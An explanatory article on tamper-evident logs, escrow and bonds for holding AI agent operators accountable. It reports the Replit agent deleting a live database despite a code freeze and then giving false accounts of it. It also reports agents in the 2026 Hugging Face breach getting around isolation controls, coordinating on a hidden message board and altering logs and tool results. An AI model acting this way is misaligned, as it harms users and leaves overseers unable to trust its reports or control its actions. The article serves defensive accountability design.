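# Optional bonds, escrow and permanent logs for AI agent actions: how they work and when they help

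## What durable-consequence mechanisms are

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as paying a bill, sending mail or changing a database. Its operator is the person or company that runs it and is responsible for it. A durable-consequence mechanism is an arrangement the operator makes before the agent acts, so that the operator alone cannot later erase the record of the action or escape its consequences. The main types are logs that make later changes detectable, escrow, which holds back payment until the work meets agreed conditions, and bonds, which are deposits the operator loses if the agent breaks a stated rule. Researchers published most of the designs in 2025 and 2026. So far, the evidence for them comes from formal arguments and from laboratory tests on benchmarks, simulations and test networks, with little experience from the field.

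### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it in ordinary language. Lemkin had put the project under a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without his permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which according to Fortune (2025) held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

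Lemkin's best evidence that the agent had deleted his data was the agent's own chat replies, which he saved and posted on X, as Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reported. The replies described database commands run without permission and the destruction of all production data. But a language model's account of its own conduct is output like any other, so it can be false. Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. Its replies also included the false claim that a rollback was impossible because every version of the database was gone. Lemkin later found that the rollback worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), and Replit's quick-start documentation, quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, listed database changes among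 the things a rollback reverts.

He got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company would refund him "for the trouble" and conduct a postmortem, as NDTV reported. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that this refund depended only on the chief executive's goodwill. Masad's announcement began "We saw Jason's post", and a customer without a following might not have been offered one.

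A refund is also a poor measure of the damage. Lemkin had reported $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan after three and a half days of work. That sum reflects how much he had used the service, not what the database was worth or the days he lost over it. The problem extends beyond Replit. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms of mid-2025 capped liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions.

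They also object that a user with a claim may depend on logs held by the company facing the claim, and that the agent itself may have tampered with those logs. They cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into a 2026 break-in at the Hugging Face platform by OpenAI agents. In about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned.

### What each family makes hard to erase

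Anyone outside the operator who deals with an agent, or whom its actions affect, is a counterparty. Lemkin was one, and so, at one remove, were the executives whose records disappeared. (The literature is untidy about the operator. Hua and colleagues write "agent provider", while other authors keep "provider" for the company behind a database or a cloud service.)

An append-only log lets its keeper add entries but not change or remove them without detection. Detection usually relies on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. If someone alters the data, the fingerprint no longer matches. A checkpoint is a signed or published hash of the log up to a given entry, held by someone other than the log's keeper. In the system that Hua and colleagues built, the recording software sends the user a new signed checkpoint after every entry. With the latest checkpoint, Lemkin could have exposed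 any later edit to the entries it covered, without relying on screenshots or the agent's description of events.

A log that nobody can alter may still be wrong or incomplete. Hua and colleagues assume that the operator has correctly installed their recording software at every point where the agent calls a tool. If an action bypasses that software, the log has no entry for it.

In escrow, a third party or a smart contract holds the customer's money until stated conditions are met. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and releases funds by fixed rules. The operator cannot take the money first and argue about quality later, and the customer cannot take it back once the work is done. If Lemkin's fees had been held in escrow until he accepted a working application, he could have avoided paying for a failed one without relying on anyone's goodwill. But the most an operator can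 lose through escrow is the price of the job, even if an agent on a $600 job destroys something worth far more.

A bond ensures that money is available to pay a penalty. The operator posts a deposit in advance, from its own money or a guarantor's, and forfeits some or all of it if the agent is found to have broken a stated rule. Blockchain texts call this forfeiture "slashing". The deposit can be larger than the fee, so it can in principle cover a larger loss, though the operator then has to tie up more money. Hua and colleagues give the example of an email assistant that may write only to listed recipients. The operator deposits 1 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and the user receives 0.1 ether if a breach is proven. (They call the account an escrow, but it is a bond because it holds the operator's own pledge.) Another rule they implemented forbids destructive actions without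 permission, which is close to what Lemkin had asked for with his freeze.

The verifier is the party or program that checks the evidence and decides whether a claimed breach happened. The evidence may include receipts, which are signed statements of what an action did or what a repair restored. Some designs also include a challenge window, a period in which others can dispute a claim before it becomes final.

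These parts depend on one another. A bond is hard to enforce if the operator can rewrite the evidence, and even a perfect log doesn't provide money for compensation.

### Between prevention and the courtroom

Most current safeguards act before harm occurs. A permission system controls which tool calls an agent may make, sometimes by requiring a person's approval, and a sandbox confines the agent to certain files and networks. Masad's announced fixes for Replit were mostly of this kind. He promised automatic separation of development and production databases, a mode in which the agent could plan without touching code, and better rollbacks. These changes make a repeat less likely or less damaging, but they don't establish what evidence will count, or what the company will owe the next customer, if one happens anyway.

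A permitted action can still go wrong. An agent allowed to delete old rows may delete too many, and permission checks can't undo the damage. A lawsuit may follow, but it depends on whatever evidence survives, and the parties may have agreed on nothing in advance except a cap on liability. Under a durable-consequence mechanism, the parties agree on the rule, the evidence and the sum at stake before either knows whether anything will go wrong. Sandboxes are still needed, and disputes may still go to court.

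The mechanisms are optional, in that the operator can bind all of its agent's actions, some, or none. The choice can be very fine-grained. In *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), the operator registers a separate contract for each pairing of an action type with a resource, so it could put a bond behind deletions in one part of one database and behind nothing else. A counterparty, in turn, can refuse to deal with an unbonded agent. Hua and colleagues expect roughly this kind of pressure, with operators adopting their scheme as a guarantee of trustworthiness and perhaps as a first step towards winning contracts. They offer no evidence from actual purchasing to support this forecast.

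In the same scheme, an operator can't change a promise once it is recorded. The smart contract stores the payout together with hashes of the rule and its settings, so an operator that wants a more lenient rule has to register a new promise.

### Reversible, compensable and excluded actions

Bonds don't suit every agent action. Bindschaedler and colleagues sort actions into three classes by what anyone can do about the damage.

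- **Reversible:** the agent overwrites a file in a system that keeps earlier versions, and the software restores the previous one. A reliable undo path is enough, and nobody needs a deposit.
- **Compensable:** the agent deletes more database rows than it should, and the operator restores them from a snapshot. Some rows written since the snapshot may be gone, and the service may have been down for hours. This residual loss, the damage that remains after an attempted repair, is something the parties can count, cap and pay for out of a bond.
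- **Excluded:** the agent leaks private data to outsiders. No restore brings the data back, and nobody could have put a believable ceiling on the damage beforehand. Such actions call for hard approval before they run.

Bindschaedler and colleagues think bonds belong in the second class, and they cite the Replit deletion when they introduce the problem. The class of a deletion depends on the safeguards in place when the command runs. It is reversible if a dependable undo covers everything it touched. It is compensable if a recent snapshot exists, the recovery tool works, the parties have agreed how to measure what is left, and the deposit covers the largest payout the contract allows. If neither set of conditions holds, the same command fails the admission test and no bond covers it. Lemkin's database turned out to be recoverable, but he learned this only by trying, after the agent's replies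 had persuaded him that it wasn't. Under the scheme, the operator would have had to establish that it was recoverable before the agent ran.

One incident can also fall into more than one class. If an agent copies a customer list to an outside address and then deletes the original, a bond might cover the work of restoring the list, but not the leak. According to the paper, writing a payout cap into a contract does not make a leak compensable, because the cap limits what the operator pays, not the harm.

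### Who feels the consequence

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives reasons not to describe a bond as a punishment for the agent. The law steers human agents partly through their self-interest, using pay, fines and the threat of prison. AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how losing either would deter them. The same problem applies to reputation.

A second reason may matter more in practice. Kolt observes that AI agents often fail from lack of competence, whereas the trouble with human agents is often motivation, as when a chief executive enriches himself at the shareholders' expense. An AI customer service agent that gives wrong answers about an unfamiliar policy would be just as likely to give them with a deposit at stake.

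Kolt thinks it might backfire if developers built agents that do care about money. An agent with its own finances to protect would have a conflict of interest with the person it works for, which is the problem agency law exists to manage. An agent that valued its freedom would also have a reason to resist being shut down.

The penalty therefore has to work through people and companies. Kolt, writing about legal liability in general, proposes assigning it according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. The ability to change an agent's design or operation is one sign that someone could have prevented the harm. This reasoning applies fairly well to bonds. An operator that loses a deposit can change the agent, restrict its tools or withdraw it, and an operator that expects to lose one has a reason to do so earlier. Operators differ in how much they can change.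 A company that trains its own model can try to correct the behaviour in the model itself, while a small firm that rents a model can mostly just add restrictions or stop using it.

Under ordinary agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal exercises. Kolt quotes a warning that operators of AI programs could exploit such a rule by failing to control them. If a bond is tied to what the agent did, the operator can't avoid losing the money by pointing to how little it supervised the agent.

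### Binding and undoing

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that better-behaved models will not be enough, because training cannot assure a counterparty that a human will answer for what an agent does. They call for shared systems outside the agents, which they compare to traffic lights and speed cameras, as opposed to driver training. One such system would link an agent's actions to a legal person. Without such a link, a counterparty may not know whom to pursue for losses that a bond doesn't cover.

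Chan and colleagues include commitment devices, which are mechanisms that enforce a commitment, such as escrow payments. The rationale, from game theory, is that rational parties sometimes miss a deal that would benefit both because neither can credibly promise to keep its side. They also include rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions, such as a mistaken payment. They discuss the two in separate parts of the paper and do not present them as competing options.

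The limits of commitments are a reason to make actions easy to undo, while the limits of rollbacks are a reason to make them hard to undo. An agent that misunderstands its user may commit funds to a project the user does not support, and a firmer commitment makes that mistake worse. But a merchant whose orders can be undone at unpredictable rates will struggle to forecast demand and may resist offering rollbacks at all.

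Chan and colleagues also describe an arrangement that does some of both. Two users let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is reversed if an independent third party finds that one agent jailbroke the other (tricked it into ignoring its safeguards). The users agree in advance when the trade will be undone, so neither can cancel it merely because the price has moved.

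## Logs that show later changes

A third party who has to decide whether one agent jailbroke another needs a record that neither user could have edited after the price moved. A customer who believes an agent deleted a database without permission has the same need. An ordinary log file is not enough, because anyone who administers the machine can change a line. An append-only log reliably exposes such a change only if someone outside the operator's control had already saved the data needed to detect it.

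### From a tool call to a checkpoint

Recording begins where the agent's software passes a tool call to the tool. The major agent frameworks have hooks at this point, and Hua and colleagues use them so that a single recorder covers every tool without changes to the tools themselves. For each call, the recorder writes down the tool's name, the arguments and the reported result. If the action needed permission, it also records who or what gave it, and for which exact call. (An approval to email Alice doesn't cover a changed message or a different recipient.)

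The recorder then converts the entry into a fixed sequence of bytes. Two programs can write the same data with the fields in a different order or a number in a different format, and the hashes will differ even though nobody has tampered with the entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids these false alarms with a binary format that allows only one way to write each entry.

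Next comes the hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same output. Before hashing an entry, the recorder puts the hash of the previous entry into it. Writing *d* for an entry's own data and H for the hash function, the hash of entry *n* is

h(n) = H( d(n), h(n−1) )

with zeros in place of the missing predecessor for entry 1. Each hash therefore depends on everything before it. This is a hash chain.

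Finally, the recorder signs the latest hash together with the number of entries so far, and sends this signed message, called the checkpoint, to someone outside. In Hua and colleagues' system, the recorder creates a new signing key for each session, and the operator registers the matching public key on a blockchain before the session starts. The signature also protects the operator, because without it a customer could make up a hash and claim that the log failed to match.

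### Altering entry 2

Suppose a log records four tool calls by a database agent. The agent lists the tables (entry 1), deletes rows from the customer table (entry 2), runs a test (entry 3) and emails a status report (entry 4). The approval field in entry 2 is empty. The customer holds a signed checkpoint containing the hash of entry 4. When the customer complains a week later, the operator edits entry 2 to put the customer's name in the approval field.

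A verifier can make three comparisons. The results depend on how much of the chain the operator rewrites.

| What the operator rewrites | Entry 2 against the hash stored in entry 3 | Entry 3 against the hash stored in entry 4 | Entry 4 against the customer's checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 2 only | Fails | Matches | Matches |
| Entry 2 and the hash stored in entry 3 | Matches | Fails | Matches |
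| Entry 2 and the hashes stored in entries 3 and 4 | Matches | Matches | Fails |
| The same, but the customer kept no checkpoint | Matches | Matches | Nothing to compare |

If the operator changes entry 2 alone, the checkpoint still matches, because entry 4 and the hash stored inside it are the same as before. A verifier who looked only at the latest hash would miss the edit, so the verifier has to walk the whole chain. (Hua and colleagues' checkpoints hash all the records so far together, so any edit to them changes the final value.)

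A careful operator will also rewrite everything after entry 2, which is easy because a laptop can recompute a very long chain quickly. Signing every entry would stop an intruder or agent who lacks the key, but not an operator who has it. Once the chain is rebuilt, only the customer's checkpoint reveals the edit, and it shows only that something in the first four entries has changed. To find out what entry 2 originally contained, the verifier needs an earlier copy.

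The end of the chain is a separate weak point because nothing follows entry 4. The operator can edit or remove that entry without breaking any link. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, gives two remedies for entries missing from the end and recommends using both: publishing the latest hash regularly and keeping the log in a store that accepts only additions.

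### Short proofs from Merkle trees

A hash chain is awkward when an auditor wants to check one entry. To show that entry 2 belongs under the checkpoint for entry 4, the operator must also hand over entries 3 and 4, because the auditor has to recompute every hash from entry 2 to the checkpoint. For an early entry in a log of a million entries, the operator must hand over nearly the whole log.

A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs instead. The recorder hashes each of the four entries to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then hashes *a* and *b* together to get *e*, *c* and *d* together to get *f*, and *e* and *f* together to get the root, which goes into the checkpoint. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the operator supplies entry 2, *a* and *f*. The auditor hashes entry 2 to get *b*, hashes *a* and *b* together to get *e*, hashes *e* and *f* together, and compares the result with the root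 in the checkpoint. If the operator has altered entry 2, the auditor's values for *b*, *e* and the root will all differ from the originals.

The auditor needed only two hashes and never saw the other entries. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for an entry in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

These techniques all predate AI agents. Timestamping authorities sign the hash of a document together with the time, so that its owner can later prove the document existed by then. Bindschaedler and colleagues take their account of what a log can prove after a break-in from Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's 1999 work on audit logs. They credit Certificate Transparency, a 2013 specification, with establishing Merkle proofs for append-only logs. Under that specification, public logs list the certificates that browsers use to confirm which website they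 have reached, so a website's owner can look for any it never requested.

### What a matching checkpoint leaves open

A matching checkpoint establishes integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the covered entries since the recorder signed them. A customer with a grievance usually also needs the log to be complete, with an entry for every relevant action, the entries to be true, and the log to be available to the customer or a verifier when the dispute arises.

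A false entry passes every check in the table above. Suppose the database tool had a bug and reported deleting 12 rows when it had deleted 1,200. The recorder would write down 12, hash it and sign it, and the customer would hold a valid checkpoint for a false record. Hua and colleagues assume in their model that the recorded calls, arguments and outcomes are true. Bindschaedler and colleagues follow Schneier and Kelsey in holding that nobody can rely on entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine. Older entries are still useful if their hashes had already been sent elsewhere.

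An omitted entry leaves even less evidence. If the agent deletes the rows through a route that bypasses the recorder, the log contains only entries 1 to 3, and the checkpoint for entry 3 matches. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their verifier can detect that a whole batch of entries has disappeared, but not that an entry never reached the recorder.

A hash can't be turned back into the entry it came from, so if the operator loses the log, or claims to have lost it, the customer's checkpoint proves only that a log existed. Under Hua and colleagues' rules, an operator that fails to produce a matching log loses the claim, which gives the operator a reason to keep the log.

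### Recording before acting

Muruaga addresses omission by requiring each action to be recorded before it runs. A gateway outside the model applies six checks to every tool call before letting it through. The evidence check requires that the gateway can reach the log store, where it commits an evidence package before the action runs. The package contains the action, the identity behind it, the permissions and policy version in force, the parameters, the decision and a hash link to the previous package. If the gateway can't reach the store, it refuses the call.

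Under this rule no action should run without an entry, and Muruaga describes the audit trail as complete. That holds only if every route to the tools passes through the gateway and both the gateway and the store can be trusted. Muruaga treats both as trusted components, assuming that the attacker can't compromise them. This assumption is reasonable if the worry is a hijacked agent, but it is less useful to a customer who suspects the operator, because the operator will usually run the gateway.

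To narrow this gap, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the operator run the gateway in a trusted execution environment, though they haven't built this. Such an environment is a protected area of a processor that can issue a signed statement of which code it is running. An outsider could then check that the gateway was the published version. A stolen signing key, or a channel outside the protected area, would still defeat the check.

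An entry written before an action also can't contain the result. For example, it can show that an agent requested to delete rows from the customer table and that the gateway allowed the request, but not how many rows were deleted. An operator that wants to record the result too needs a second entry after the action.

The evidence for the rule is a formal design and a laboratory test. Muruaga wrote 23 attacks, assuming the attacker knew the whole system, and the one that tried to avoid leaving evidence failed. All six checks together took no more than 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases, measured on an idle machine and excluding network trips. Storing the log on a remote server would add to that time.

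The rule's larger drawback is that the agent stops working whenever the log store does. That seems acceptable for an agent that can delete production data, but it would be a nuisance with little benefit for one that looks up opening hours. The Flight Recorder instead lets the agent keep working when the blockchain that holds its checkpoints is unreachable, but new entries stay exposed to rewriting until the connection returns.

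### Tests of the Agent Flight Recorder

Besides a tool's name and result, each entry in Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder has fields for the action the model proposed, the verdict of any guardrail, any human approval, the command that actually ran and its effects. Other fields hold the sources and environment the agent was working from, the versions of its code and, if another agent delegated the task, that agent's identity and the limits of the delegation. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because it may be private and model companies may forbid customers to log it.

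The full contents are kept in a separate encrypted store, and the chain holds only their hashes and basic details such as the tool name and time. Each entry has its own key, so an operator can let an auditor read three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest closed. This works only when the operator cooperates and chooses what to disclose. An auditor who obtained the key for a whole batch, such as through a subpoena, could read every entry in it.

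At the end of each batch, the recorder combines the Merkle root with that of the previous batch and posts the result, 32 bytes and a pointer back, to a public blockchain as the checkpoint. This also prevents the operator from showing the customer and a regulator two different histories, each internally consistent. Neither could detect the deception from their own copy alone, but both can check their copies against the same public value.

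The tests used artificial and recorded tool calls rather than a live agent. A program generated streams of up to 10,000 artificial calls of eight kinds, and the researchers separately replayed five recorded runs of a real coding agent, containing 38 events in total. On the artificial stream, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event and used 512 bytes. Plain logging already took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the abstract presents the totals as additions. Roughly one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was closing a batch and signing a blockchain transaction. That is still short compared with most tool calls, and an operator could do the signing in the background.

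To estimate what the blockchain part would cost in real use, the researchers sent 100 transactions to a test network. With batches of 100 events, they estimate that logging 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Larger batches cost less but leave entries exposed for longer. With batches of 1,000 and one event per second, an intruder has up to 17 minutes to rewrite entries before their hashes leave the machine.

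To test detection, the researchers tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions.

| Type of tampering | No hashing | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With blockchain checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two histories | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

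The hash chain missed changes only in the last entry, for the reason given in the four-entry example, and it raised no false alarms. These are good results, but they follow from the mathematics, since an altered entry has a different hash whatever its position. They show that the software works as designed, but they don't measure how often operators tamper with logs or whether anyone would check.

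The researchers also planted failures in artificial logs and searched for them. A text search for guardrail decisions in the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the structured fields returned only that one. Any well-organised log might have done as well, and the researchers acknowledge that the plain log was a weak baseline and that they wrote the questions themselves. They also didn't compare their system with signed digests or timestamping, so they support using a blockchain with an argument about trust rather than with measurements.

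### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face gives some idea of what investigators can learn from logs when real agents misbehave on a large scale. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

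Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of an unsanctioned message board that agents had used to communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep those agents apart.

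The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They identified the agent that set up the board on 8 July, followed the growth of the attack through 11 July, and traced assignments from one agent to another. The transcripts included the models' reasoning, so the investigators could also study why agents joined. The Flight Recorder omits reasoning and would have given them much less evidence about why agents joined.

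But the records had gaps. The investigators searched the transcripts for the actions that had written 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' temporary computing environments reset. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. An earlier message board was lost entirely because OpenAI erased it on 6 July when it replaced the affected software during a security response.

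By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out. Some of the records were also false. METR found deliberate alterations in over 7% of the transcripts, but they were all small and obvious.

Access depended on OpenAI, which selected the transcripts, attested that they were unredacted, and twice invited the investigators back after an initial two-day visit. METR found the company's staff forthcoming and saw no sign of redaction, but the investigators still had to take OpenAI's word on points that a checkpoint could have settled.

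A checkpoint held outside OpenAI on 13 July would have shown whether anyone changed the covered messages in the week before the copy. Numbering the entries would have made many of the gaps obvious, and recording the time of each action would have removed the need to estimate it. But a checkpoint could not have restored the erased board or corrected an entry that was false from the start.

Better logs would not have made the material easier to read either. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents and used roughly $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The reading agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out having been misled by them.

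### Who should hold the log

An agent should be able to write to its log only through the recorder. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood researcher on the team, reports that agents changed some logs within their reach. The transcripts came from other records, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in changing those. As far as anyone can tell, the evidence was protected because it was kept somewhere the agents couldn't edit.

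The operator can keep the full log, and often has to, because the entries contain private data. But someone else should also hold the checkpoints, because a checkpoint held only by the operator proves very little in a dispute with a customer. Checkpoints can't restore lost entries, so a second copy of the log on a separate system is also worth having.

The right outsider depends on who might end up in a dispute. For a company's internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough. Two companies that regularly deal with each other can agree in advance on a timestamping authority or a shared public log, which may well be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. A blockchain is worthwhile when the parties have no intermediary they both trust, such as when two strangers' agents make a deal. Amazon's CloudTrail, a logging service for its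 cloud customers, already produces chained digests, but anyone relying on them has to trust Amazon, so they aren't enough if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

Hua and colleagues' recorder also posts a checkpoint to a blockchain at intervals, for example after 10 new records or 30 seconds. This copy is for customers who don't keep their own, which is probably most of them.

Somebody also has to check the log. An operator can delay posting its checkpoints, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that only an outside watcher would notice. They suggest that operators of recorders could put up a deposit that anyone who proves fraud could claim, but they leave this to future work.

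### What the law requires

Some companies in the European Union will be required to keep logs. Under *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation. For certain biometric systems, the article also sets minimum contents for the logs, including the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified a match.

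The EU AI Act divides the duty to keep these logs between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. An operator may be either or both. *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires. Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months, according to aai-institute's summary of Article 26(6).

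None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in some of the products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The EU postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027 through an amending regulation, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (law firm note by Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The regulation's recitals list late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities among the reasons (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

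Many agents will fall outside both annexes. A coding assistant like Replit's isn't high-risk merely because it can delete a database. Where the logging duty does apply, Article 12 doesn't require hashes, signatures or a checkpoint held outside the company, though these would make the log convincing to a customer. A log that the company's own administrator can edit appears to satisfy the article.

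The 2026 Singapore Consensus, international guidance by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report includes auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, but warns that practices under these principles vary considerably in maturity. The guidance isn't binding, so an operator can still decide whether to hash its logs, who receives the checkpoints and how often, and how long to keep entries beyond any legal minimum. It may hesitate to adopt these measures because others can use a log it can't quietly edit as evidence against it.

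## Escrow: holding payment until the work is accepted

A log can show that an agent did bad work, but a client who paid in advance still has to get the money back. Escrow avoids this by holding the payment until someone accepts the work. Crapis, Lim and colleagues proposed *ERC-8183*, a draft standard for escrow contracts on Ethereum, in February 2026 and published sample code with it. The standard has three roles: a client who pays, a provider who does the work (in practice the agent's operator), and an evaluator who decides whether the work is acceptable.

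### One job from deposit to payment

Suppose a client will pay $50 for an agent to merge duplicate records in a customer database. The client creates a job on the contract, giving a description, a deadline and the evaluator's blockchain address. Once the price is on record, the client deposits $50, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar).

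When the agent finishes, the operator submits a short reference to the result, such as a hash. The result stays off the blockchain, so the evaluator must get it separately. If the evaluator accepts it, the contract pays the operator $50 minus any fees. If the evaluator rejects it, the client gets the full $50 back. If the evaluator does nothing, the client can recover the money after the deadline.

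| State | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Client or operator | Propose a price |
| Open | Client | Deposit the money or cancel |
| Funded | Operator | Submit the work |
| Funded | Evaluator | Reject the job, which refunds the client |
| Submitted | Evaluator | Accept or reject the work |
| Funded or Submitted, after the deadline | Anyone | Trigger a refund to the client |
| Completed, Rejected or Expired | Nobody | The job is over |

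After depositing, the client can't withdraw the money alone, which protects an operator that has already started work. However, the client chooses the evaluator and may take the role itself.

Someone has to call the contract to trigger the refund after the deadline. In the sample code, the function for accepting work doesn't check the time, so an evaluator can still accept the job after the deadline and pay the operator until someone claims the refund. A cautious client would set up a program to claim it as soon as the deadline passes.

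The sample code also lacks a price check that the standard requires. Under the standard, the client states the expected price when depositing, and the deposit fails if the price on record is different. The sample contract takes whatever price the operator last set, up to the amount the client has allowed it to withdraw, so an operator could raise the price just before the deposit. The contract's administrator can also change the fees or replace the code while jobs are under way, so anyone who uses the sample as written has to trust the administrator with the money.

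### What a refund doesn't cover

Suppose the agent merges records from different customers and deletes the originals, and the client has to spend $5,000 rebuilding them. If the evaluator notices in time and rejects the work, the client gets $50 back but is still $5,000 worse off. If the evaluator accepts the work before anyone notices, the client loses $5,050. Escrow therefore saves the client at most $50, or 1% of the damage. The client would need a bond to cover the rest. The customers whose records disappeared aren't parties to the job, so the contract pays them nothing.

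Escrow works much better when the worst likely result is missing or useless work. A client who orders a slide deck and receives a bad one loses little beyond the fee and some time.

The client risks more when the agent needs the client's money to do the job. ERC-8183 allows for this through hooks, optional contracts that run before and after each step. In one of the standard's examples, a client hires an agent to exchange one digital currency for another. The hook sends the operator the money to be exchanged as soon as the client funds the job, and the operator must deposit the new currency before submitting the work.

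But an operator that takes the capital and never submits anything loses only its fee. The recovery steps in the example return the fee to the client and any deposited currency to the operator, but none returns the client's capital. A real version of this hook would need a step that does, or the client would need some other protection.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

One such protection is insurance. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) presents the Agentic Risk Standard, under which the fee always goes into escrow and the client can choose to insure their capital. This standard is separate from the insurance scheme by Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, which relies on signed logs.

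To insure capital that an agent will handle, the client pays a premium to an underwriter, a firm that takes on the risk. The underwriter can also require the agent's operator to post collateral, which is in effect a bond against the failures the policy covers. The agent receives the capital only after the client has paid the premium and the operator has posted any required collateral.

In the paper's example, a user called Andy wants $10 changed into Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the premium is $0.20 and the operator posts $1 as collateral. If a covered failure loses the $10, Andy gets the fee back from escrow and files a claim for the loss. The underwriter pays up to the policy limit, and the operator's $1 offsets part of the cost. (The amounts are only there to show the steps. Few people would pay $2.20 to exchange $10.)

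Andy can also refuse the premium, or the operator can refuse to post collateral. The job can then continue only if Andy signs a statement accepting the full risk.

This kind of insurance suits losses with an obvious price. Hua, Peng and colleagues model only monetary assets and say that extending the standard to other assets depends heavily on the context. To insure the customer database, the client and the underwriter would first have to agree on its value.

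### A simulated insurance market

To see how the insurance might work, Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which an agent handled a client's capital. Half the jobs involved less than about $55, but a few were much larger. The chance of losing the capital varied from job to job and averaged 15%. The underwriter asked for more collateral when it thought a job was riskier, and it set the premium with this formula:

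premium = p × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

Here *p* is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure, *M* is the capital, *D* is the collateral and *λ* is the underwriter's margin. With $100 of capital, a 10% chance of failure, $40 of collateral and no margin, the premium is $6.

Simulated clients bought insurance when they expected to lose more than the premium. The chance that an operator agreed to post collateral fell from 90% when the amount was tiny to 10% when it equalled the full capital. If an operator refused, the client went ahead uninsured half the time and otherwise cancelled.

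With perfect risk estimates and no margin, clients insured 44.6% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61% compared with a market without insurance. With a margin of 100%, they insured only 12.6% of jobs and their average loss fell by 24%. Between 12% and 23% of failures were prevented, mainly because demands for collateral stopped some risky jobs from going ahead.

These reductions overstate the benefit to clients because they leave out the premiums. With perfect estimates and no margin, the premium equals the underwriter's expected payout. Insured clients as a group therefore pay for those payouts themselves, and their net gain comes from the collateral that operators forfeit. The study also leaves out the value of good jobs cancelled because of collateral.

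When premiums included no margin, the underwriter ended the run 1,412 in debt. According to the paper, this suggests that such premiums are too low to cover the largest losses. But under the paper's formula the underwriter should break even on average, so the deficit was probably bad luck. A real underwriter would still need a margin to survive bad luck, but one run isn't enough to determine how large it should be.

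In the most extreme case of underestimating risk, the underwriter missed every risk and charged nothing. Clients insured 82% of jobs, and the underwriter ended 67,483 in debt. A policy can therefore be popular even if the underwriter can't honour it for long.

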